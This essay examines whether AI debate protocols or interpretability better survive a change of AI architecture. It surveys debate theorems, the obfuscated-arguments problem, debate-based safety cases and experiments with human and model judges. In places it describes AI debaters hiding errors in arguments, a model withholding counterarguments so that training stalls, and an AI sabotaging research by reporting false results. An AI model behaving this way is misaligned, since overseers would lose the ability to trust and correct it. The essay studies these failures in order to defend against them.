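# Oversight protocols versus interpretability as hedges against a change of AI architecture

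## Oversight protocols, interpretability and what a change of architecture could mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most alignment experiments now use large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A network's architecture is its design: its components, how they connect and how it produces output. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes how much to draw on each of the other tokens available to it, an operation called attention.

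Nobody knows whether the AI systems that eventually pose serious dangers will be transformers, or even language models. If they are not, today's research could lose much of its value. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to hedge by putting some effort into work that would keep its value if other work lost it. Oversight protocols and interpretability are two hedges that are often suggested. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge supervises a stronger AI, using the AI's outputs. Interpretability is the study of a network's internal representations and computations. Protocols never look inside the network, so they may be the better hedge, but that depends on what each line of research produces and how much the architecture changes.

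### Supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor

The usual ways of training an AI require people who can tell good work from bad. People can demonstrate an easy task. For a harder one, they can compare the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Neither method works when people cannot tell which output is better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as examples. A developer who trains on such a task anyway will probably reward something measurable, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a capable system may find that manipulating users is the quickest way to a high score.

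In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect oversight to become harder as the gap between AI and overseer widens, and conclude that AI will have to help with it. This research area is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the area's central question as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system without being able to reproduce its reasoning.

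Debate is the protocol with the most theory behind it. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Training rewards each debater only for winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey everything relevant to the choice, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that decides it. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may vary with the setting. They also proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with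 limited computing power can settle problems far harder than any it could check alone.

Iterated amplification relies on delegation instead of argument. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the team's answer in a single step. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model, so the team can answer slightly harder questions. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. By the end, if all goes well, the model approximates an enormous team of copies of that person. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of links, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers.

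### Looking inside the network

An oversight protocol can respond only to the evidence its judge receives. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an oversight signal derived from behaviour has the same limits as behavioural testing, because a model may act well in every situation testers try and badly in another. Interpretability could supply a different kind of evidence, but the paper cautions that there is no settled way to tell internal features that reflect robust alignment from those that reflect superficial heuristics.

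When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of interpreting them. In concept-based work, the researcher starts with a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, and looks for where the network represents it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

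Reverse engineering starts from the network instead. The researcher takes it apart, guesses what each part does and tests the guess. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions or components inside the network that stand for recognisable concepts. One way to find them is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. Circuits can work in ways quite unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do clock arithmetic, where the numbers wrap round, using a Fourier transform, a method its investigators recognised only in retrospect.

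### Three sizes of change

The mildest change is a new network that still reads and writes text. A state-space model, for example, carries a fixed-size running state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Chong, 2025) replaces attention with a geometric operation on nearby pairs of tokens. Its models, which have 13 to 18 million parameters, came within about 10 to 15 percent of same-sized transformers on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Commercial systems are many thousands of times larger, so this is weak evidence that attention is dispensable. Someone who read only the transcripts might not notice such a change, but interpretability methods that analyze attention patterns would no longer apply.

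A larger change would be for models to stop reasoning in text. Today's strongest models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps in words, before they answer. In latent reasoning, those steps stay in internal vectors. The company Pathway is developing models that reason this way, including one with 150 million parameters. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that verbalising the steps is not the optimal way to reason. Such a model could still take part in a debate if it can write statements, but the judge could no longer see how it arrived at them.

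Systems not built on text are the furthest from today's models. A world model learns to predict how an environment changes, often from video or action data, and Yann LeCun's research programme is the best-known attempt to reach general intelligence by that route. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, learned no language. Someone would have to add language to a system like that before it could debate in English.

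Text-free systems and models that reason outside text involve more than a change of architecture. "Paradigm change" is the better term when the training data, the training goal or the medium of thought also differs from today's language models. Shah and colleagues use "paradigm" more broadly. They define the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, and using learning and search to turn these into capabilities. Their examples of a real alternative are computer emulations of people and systems that make minimal use of learning. A world model that learned from video would still fall inside the current paradigm on that definition. They concede that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate after a paradigm shift, but replacing transformers would not by itself be a shift in their sense.

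### Expectations of a successor to the transformer

In late 2026 it is unclear whether another architecture will replace the transformer. Transformer language models lead and keep improving, but experienced, well-funded people are working on replacements. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the lead to scaling, because transformers improve unusually smoothly with more data, parameters and computation. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, left Google to head architecture research at OpenAI. 虎嗅's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google had spent about $2.7 billion in 2024 on the deal that brought back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team. It also describes a growing view in the industry that the next generation cannot just be a bigger transformer. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构*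 (2026) reported that in August the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek and a former leader of Google's model work were also pursuing a next-generation architecture. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting someone to find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the recurrent networks before them.

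Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine-learning researcher, that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side but expected to lose, according to an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. Rush thought that laboratories planning huge training runs years ahead would not risk a new design, and that chipmakers would entrench the transformer further by building it into their hardware.

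At the start of December 2026, the bet had a month to run. Forecasters have favored Frankle, but with very different levels of confidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance, as of November 2025, of still leading on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, stood at 64% in April 2026. Some of that gap may come from the terms, since Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count. Almost every mainstream model is still based on the transformer, so Frankle will very probably win unless he and Rush disagree over definitions.

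Transformers winning the bet would settle little about dangerous AI, which may arrive later. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* gave only a 44% chance that the first artificial general intelligence will be a transformer, even though its definition includes linear attention and other direct variants. Thin markets like this one deserve little weight. Still, one can consistently expect transformers to win the bet and give about even odds that later systems will be transformers.

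### The argument for protocols, and the reply

No one appears to have published the strongest form of the argument for protocols, so the version here is a reconstruction. The closest thing to a source is Irving and colleagues' remark that "using debate does not restrict the structure of the agents".

The rules of debate specify questions, answers, statements, a judge and a reward for winning, but not layers, attention or weights. The 2018 paper treats AlphaZero playing Go against itself as a debate judged by the rules of the game. In its one machine experiment, which involved no transformer and no language, the debaters were a search program that revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a small image classifier. A procedure that makes sense for a Go program, a pixel-revealing search and a chatbot has a fair chance of making sense for the next architecture. An interpretability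 result describes a particular network, and if a successor is built from different components, a circuit that took a year to map may have no counterpart in it. Somebody who cannot predict the architecture should therefore invest in research that does not depend on it.

The reply, also a reconstruction, is that the rules are neutral but this helps little, because rules alone don't make a system safe. Training under those rules would make a system safer if it produced honest debaters, and whether it does depends on how the system learns. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this criticism of the existing theory, which establishes that a debater has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct but doesn't address how to ensure that a model learns to give correct answers.

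The judge also has to understand the statements. Irving and colleagues named debate in natural language as their eventual goal, and for most important questions a human judge has no other medium. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some good decisions rest on statistical patterns with no short description in words, and that oversight methods need to handle these somehow. Most tests of debate on realistic questions have used language models, or people, arguing in English. By contrast, researchers can at least try a probe or a sparse autoencoder on any neural network, because every neural network has activations. On this view, protocol research is as tied to language models as interpretability is, and it looks independent only because its theorems don't include them.

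Both sides can find support in the two reasons Shah and colleagues give for concentrating on debate. Its theoretical properties let researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and language models make it possible to test debate in practice. Without language models, only the theoretical reason would still hold.

### Guarantees, methods and findings

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of results. Research in either field can produce guarantees (theorems under stated assumptions), methods (procedures that others can run again) and findings (measured facts about particular models). Transfer, the extent to which a result still holds or works on a different kind of system, means something different for each. A guarantee transfers if the new system meets its assumptions. A method transfers if people can run it on the new system and still get something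 useful from it. The only way to know whether a finding transfers is to measure again on the new system.

| | Oversight protocols | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With ideal debaters, a limited judge can settle problems far harder than it could check alone | Logical consistency between statements and their negations does not single out a feature for truth |
| Method | Debate, iterated amplification | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
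| Finding | Training language models to debate raised a judge's accuracy by about 4% on a reading task | One small transformer does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform |

The guarantee in the interpretability column concerns contrast-consistent search, a technique that looks in a network's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, in the hope of locating the network's representation of truth. Later work, summarised by Shah and colleagues, showed that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition just as well. The result is unwelcome, but it is not specific to transformers.

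A fair test of whether protocols or interpretability would better survive a change of architecture has to compare guarantees with guarantees, methods with methods and findings with findings. The argument for protocols gets much of its force from comparing a guarantee, the debate theorem, with a finding such as the arithmetic circuit. Interpretability looks safer if the sparse autoencoder, a method for any network with activations, is compared with the 4% gain, a finding from one training set-up on one reading-comprehension dataset.

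Oversight protocols are clearly ahead of interpretability on guarantees. Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current ways of decomposing networks among interpretability's open problems. But the protocols' lead matters only to the extent that a future system is likely to meet the assumptions of their theorems. Neither field's findings are especially likely to survive a change of architecture. It is harder to say which field's methods would hold up better, and the answer may well differ between a network that only replaces attention and one that learned from video.

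## What the debate theorems assume about the AI

A set of theorems about debate is the strongest reason to think that oversight research doesn't need to examine a network's internals. Whether the theorems would apply to a new kind of AI depends on what they assume about the debaters.

### One clause out of 1,024

Suppose an AI called Alice drafts a contract of 1,024 clauses and claims that every clause follows the client's instructions. The judge is a lawyer who has time to read only one clause. A second AI, Bob, wins if the judge finds a fault. Alice splits her claim into one about clauses 1 to 512 and one about clauses 513 to 1,024. Bob picks which of the two to dispute, and Alice splits that one again. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, a single clause remains after ten rounds, and the judge reads it.

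If the whole contract is sound, Alice wins whichever clauses Bob disputes. If clause 700 is faulty, Bob disputes clauses 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on down to 700. Bob could have named clause 700 immediately, but halving is more useful when nobody has written out the sub-claims in advance, because the debaters then need to produce only the sub-claims along one path.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort as the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect. If the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on all n of its inputs, a judge who may flip coins must inspect at least on the order of log n bits. For 1,024 inputs, the base-2 logarithm is 10, which is also the number of choices Bob makes in the example.

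A claim that everything on a list is true has only one layer, "for every". Harder questions have several layers, which alternate between "there is" and "for every". For example, does White have a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a further move that leads to a win? In a debate on that question, Alice chooses White's moves, Bob chooses Black's, and the judge needs to look only at the final position. Irving and colleagues used this structure in 2018 to prove that debate with optimal play lets a judge limited to polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. (An amount is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) If a single AI instead wrote out a proof for the judge to check, they could answer only questions in NP, the class of problems whose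 solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

"Optimal play" means that both debaters always find the best move, which could take an exponential number of steps in the hardest PSPACE problems. Most of the later theory is an attempt to weaken this assumption.

### Human judgement as a black box

An older theorem, IP = PSPACE, seems to make the second debater unnecessary (IP stands for interactive proof). In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the two can exchange messages and the judge can flip coins.

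The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, using 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the right answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at numbers like 7 or 12, which have no meaning in logic. The judge picks such numbers at random, modulo a large prime, and tests the prover's claims there. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the judge will almost certainly catch a prover who lies about the original formula.

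Now suppose part of the formula is the client's answer to a question about the contract. The judge can ask the client whether clause 700 is acceptable and get a yes or a no. But the arithmetic version needs answers to questions in which a number such as 7 or 12 replaces a yes or no, and the client can't answer those. The trick would work only if somebody could write down the client's judgement as a formula.

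*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that anyone can query but not inspect. It points out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box. Complexity theorists say that a proof relativises if it still works when all parties can consult the same black box. The two-debater proof relativises because the alternating game stays the same. Alice and Bob choose their moves as before, and at the end the judge puts an ordinary question to the black box.

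A second debater is not always necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, shows that one prover can be enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. The paper defends this condition by arguing that people make mistakes, so a result that depended on every one of their answers would not mean much. The contract does not meet the condition, because one bad clause out of 1,024 changes the verdict.

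In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, only the judge is a black box. It stands for human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. The AI debaters are programs with limited running time, and the theorems make assumptions about what those programs can do. These assumptions vary even among single-prover protocols, some of which protect the judge against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, and others only against one that runs in polynomial time.

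One easily overlooked assumption is that the debaters can consult the black box too, which in training means predicting what a human would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable because pretrained models already contain a great deal of information about human judgement. Language models get that information from human-written text. A system trained mainly on video might be just as capable in other ways but predict a lawyer's verdict badly, and then it would not meet the theorem's assumptions about the honest debater.

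### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the contract example, Bob knew that clause 700 was faulty. A debater with unlimited computing power would always know this, but real debaters have limits, and experiments with people showed how much that matters. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood a physics problem stood in for capable AIs. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who didn't know the subject. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after ten minutes at most.

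Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions or changed the subject. The team then made debaters focus on one disputed claim per round, but the dishonest debater used vague phrases and decided later what they meant. To stop that, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copies can't confer, so a debater who keeps shifting the meaning of a phrase will contradict itself. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

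It also adds the assumption that someone can copy the AI as it was earlier. The human debaters could only approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two. With software it is possible whatever the architecture, but it takes computing resources. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds a single-prover protocol on the same ability and treats saving and restoring the AI's state as using no resources, while conceding that each restore of a real model copies its state and that the protocol needs a restore before every query. The resources needed would depend somewhat on the architecture, because a state-space model's running state has a fixed size, whereas a transformer's stored record of earlier tokens grows with the length of the debate.

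The team found no fix for the next problem, which was that a dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020) and thought it might be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as debate. Irving, who also worked on the experiments, described the tactic to 80,000 Hours in 2026. When the honest debater protests that there must be a flaw somewhere, the dishonest debater answers that anyone who really knew of a flaw could point to it.

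In the contract example, suppose Alice and Bob both know that one of the 1,024 clauses is faulty, but neither knows which. Bob can then only guess at each split, and he will reach the faulty clause in one out of 1,024 debates on average. Rewarding debaters for winning would therefore teach Alice to write contracts with faults that neither debater can locate.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, formalises the problem. It adds a second black box for the AI's heuristics, the quick judgements it has learned to make without spelling out its steps. This box can answer every question the human can and some the human can't, though it may also return "don't know". The post assumes that a program can expand any single heuristic judgement into a longer series of steps that people can check. One reason to believe this is that many computer scientists think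 any physical computation can run on an ordinary computer with only a polynomial slowdown. If they are right, the human-checkable version is at most polynomially longer. But a polynomial can be enormous, and an AI that reached a conclusion in a moment might need more steps to justify it than anyone could write out. Debate has to avoid writing out most of these steps, and a dishonest debater can hide a mistake in the ones left out.

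This is the clearest debate result that does not depend on architecture, and it is unfavorable to debate. The problem appeared in debates between people, and its mathematical form requires only that debaters have limited computing power. A successor to the transformer would almost certainly have the same problem.

### Three protocols for limited debaters

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, limits the honest debater to polynomial time and gives the dishonest one unlimited time. One debater, Alice, writes out every step in reaching an answer. The other, Bob, points to one step that he claims is wrong, either because Alice broke the instructions or mispredicted a human judgement, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation that takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The number of human judgements stays constant however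 long the computation is.

Real human judgements vary, so in a second version Alice states the probability of each answer and Bob can challenge it. In this version, a small change in the probabilities of the human answers may change the probability of the computation's final answer by at most K times as much, a requirement that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* restates as a K-Lipschitz condition. The researchers also checked the main theorem for this case in the proof assistant Lean.

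The more restrictive condition is that the AI must be able to write out its reasoning in natural language, at whatever length, so that careful human analysis could in principle confirm every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The condition rules out obfuscation by assuming that the honest debater can carry out the whole human-checkable computation. The theorem would not cover a model that reached its answers by heuristics and could not expand them into such steps with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the model were honest.

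The second protocol deals with long arguments by letting one debater be uncertain. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) make Alice the prover, who breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob the estimator, who gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In every round the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one, and at the end rules on a single claim. Alice gains points for predicting the direction of Bob's errors and loses as many for getting it wrong. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes Bob's error comes out ahead even if she lost points earlier.

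Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice doesn't know where it is either, Bob can produce probabilities that she can't tell from the true ones. Her guesses about Bob's errors are then no better than chance, so she gains almost nothing on average by lying. The proof also shows that Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice to find such probabilities.

The result requires a stability condition, which says that an argument must not hinge on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. The contract falls far short of this condition. If all 1,024 clauses are sound and a dishonest Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being sound, as if they were independent, the chance that the whole contract is sound comes out at about 36%. Bob is off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each clause, so Alice has no large error to point to. Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI experiments, commented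 under the post that the condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods like debate.

In the post, Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because without it a liar still gains nothing, though the judge gets no reliable answer. They also prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote among them can be correct despite a few errors. They leave open how often important questions have evidence like that, and whether a human judge could tell that the pieces are independent.

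*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents the third protocol, a simpler game that handles the same class of questions. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds set by a formula, and the debate moves on to it.

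Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed as supporting it. Bob can catch the lie with probability at least 1/4 by checking one of the listed papers at random. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported the claim, a single misreported paper would reverse the result, and Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive.

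The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity (ρ), is 4 in the first case. If the debate has d levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at each level, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 sub-claims at each split, a full check would cover 970,299 final claims, while a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate 290 times would raise that chance to at least about 99%.

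This doesn't help with the contract. If Alice lists all 1,024 clauses together, the claim that they are all sound has a sensitivity of 1,024. If Alice halves the list ten times instead, each split has a sensitivity of 2, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is also 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on a given tree of sub-claims while it treats human judgement as a black box, which is why they call theirs instance-optimal. Their guarantee is also stronger than the one from 2025, because it holds for each question separately instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

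After eight years of theory, debate between AIs with realistic limits has a strong guarantee when either the AI can feasibly write out all its reasoning in steps a person could check, or the argument can withstand a few mistakes. Neither condition is specific to transformers. The first could well fail for an AI that doesn't reason in words. The second depends mostly on the question being debated, though the AI still has to find a stable argument and present it to the judge.

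### Debaters that know the same things

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can draw on the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. He added that the paper failed to state this assumption because researchers had worked with it for so long. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, "this won't hold", and she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

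This condition does little to restrict the usual way of training debaters, in which a model debates a copy of itself. Two copies of a state-space model have as much in common as two copies of a transformer. The condition is harder to meet when the debaters have different architectures. After a change of architecture, a developer might be tempted to have a familiar, well-tested transformer argue against the new and poorly understood system. The two would have learned different things in different ways, so the developer could not assume that the transformer would spot what the new system was hiding.

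Irving suggests keeping Alice and Bob similar and also letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. Bob can read the chain of thought if Alice reasons in text. But if the reasoning stays in internal vectors, Bob would need some access to Alice's network, and debate would no longer use outputs alone.

The October 2026 protocol may loosen this condition. Li and colleagues note that Bob needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to sample from it, but doesn't need to know whether her sub-claims are true. In theory, an older and weaker model could therefore play Bob against a new kind of Alice, as long as the judge can rule on whichever claim the debate ends on. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would also help only with arguments of low sensitivity, and a developer worried about one hidden backdoor in a large program has a problem much more like the contract.

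### Whether training finds the winning strategy

These theorems all describe how a game rewards its players. Training still has to produce a model that plays the game well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the November 2026 paper that criticised earlier theory for skipping this step, uses small examples to show how training can go wrong.

In one of them, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and Alice can support an answer with either of two arguments, one good and one bad. The judge rules correctly after the good argument, whatever Bob says, but agrees with Bob after the bad one. Neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is good. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until they lose. If Bob always echoes Alice's answer, there is a 1 in 4 chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument and wins every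 round. If Bob always contradicts her instead, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts.

Bob's usual objective is to minimise losses in the worst case. In that case, Alice is right every time and Bob loses every round whatever Bob says, so echoing Alice counts as optimal, even though contradicting Alice may seem the obvious strategy. The paper proposes counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. This fixes the example but not all others. In another example, opposed debaters who follow the improved objective can still give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

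Errors by the judge can do more damage in debate than false labels do in ordinary online learning. In online learning, a learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the right answer after each, and k false labels add roughly k mistakes. In debate, on some problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes when the judge is perfect, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. This lower bound holds for every possible learner, so a new architecture would not avoid it.

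In their paper, Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner also question the assumption, behind most of the theorems, that a superhuman AI is ahead of people because it can compute more. They think an AI is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world that people haven't. That seems right for much of what current models do well, but debate is less suited to this kind of advantage. A judge can follow a long calculation one step at a time, but may have no way to check a single step that rests on a pattern the AI learned from millions of examples.

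### From a theorem to a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need besides a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

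The case rests on four claims: the AI has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means being honest most of the time, the AI stays honest after training, and the setting can tolerate the few errors that remain. The debate theorems bear mainly on the second claim. Even that claim requires good human input, because a judge with a systematic bias would consistently reward wrong answers. Irving gave an example of such a bias under the prover-estimator post: people like to believe that a new safety scheme might work, and AI companies plan to use these methods to oversee AI that does safety research.

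For the third part, Buhl and colleagues rely on online training, in which debates about the AI's answers and actions continue during use and the developers keep retraining it on the results. This works only where the stakes are low, because the AI may do harm before the next round of retraining corrects it. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings.

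The first part needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model could deliberately keep some behaviour from changing by never trying the strategies that training would reinforce. For example, it could withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning it. The training curve would then flatten out, as if the model had learned to play as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they list six early ideas. Some use only behaviour, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed and seeing whether Alice's rewards fall. Others look for structure in the weights or use interpretability to explain why training has levelled off. Buhl and colleagues "strongly expect" that new white-box techniques, which examine the network itself, will be necessary.

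Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, takes a similar view of a related problem. A model may behave well on all the questions in training and badly on some similar ones. Pfau said that finding those other questions efficiently "seems to require white-box search tools". He was speaking for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which was promoting debate as a line of research at the time, so the claim did not come from interpretability researchers arguing for their own field.

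This weakens the argument for protocols as a hedge more than anything in the theorems does. The guarantee about the game may carry over to a new architecture, but a developer would still have to show that training had produced a model that plays the game properly. If that takes white-box tools, and those tools stop working when the architecture changes, the safety case fails too. The developer would then have only the behavioural checks, which Buhl and colleagues don't claim would be enough. They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

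Irving is no more confident. He told 80,000 Hours that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." He said that one can write a mathematical model of a superintelligent AI with a stock of heuristics, and then ask whether a given oversight method provably works on it. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that he co-founded and that is betting heavily on theory. In the same interview, he gave a reason to hope that such theory can outlast the transformer. Engineers have a good theory of steel beams that leaves out the atoms, and a theory of AI that combines fast computation with learned heuristics might similarly be able to leave out the architecture.

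## Debate experiments and their dependence on language models

A theory of debate may be able to leave out the architecture, but an experiment has to use an actual system. In most debate experiments since 2024 that system has been a language model, usually arguing both sides and often judging too. This is the main basis for the reply to the argument for protocols. But how far a result generalizes depends on which role the language model plays. A result about how people judge written arguments may hold for any system that can write them, while a result about how GPT-4o judges them is established only for GPT-4o.

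### People as judges

The clearest recent gain for human judges dates from October. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments on questions outside their expertise. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, not specially trained for debate. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The statements concerned ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards.

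With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single copy of the model argues for an answer the researchers assigned, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. In the consultancy group, judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only part of this gain has to come from judges following the better argument. About half of the judges held a false general belief about their topic at the start, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. A debate that merely left everybody guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%, so only the last 7.6 points require judges to have followed the better argument. There is some other evidence that they did. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with those from a group-discussion experiment, 61.3% were right after the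 debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

The judges saw only the debaters' arguments, which were at most 600 words, so any system that wrote the same words would have got the same verdicts. OpenAI's earlier debates were between people. But the result does depend on what kind of debater was lying. Claude Opus 4.5 has been through training that favours honesty, and it lied in this experiment because it was prompted to. Carro and colleagues had to add a rule that each debater stick to one line of reasoning, because otherwise two truthful models might have ended up arguing for the same position in different words. A system without that training might lie much better, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

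### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. Five were commercial models only a little less capable than the debaters, and three were much weaker open models. GPT-5.2 scored 84.9% without the debates and 90.4% with them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

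The results for people and models are hard to compare because the commercial models already knew most of the facts, probably from their training data, and had little room to improve. To correct for this, the researchers used prompts to give models true or false beliefs about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then went from 50.3% to 60.1%, about where the human judges ended up. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs went from 13.1% to 8.1%, moving further from the truth. But the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first instruction.

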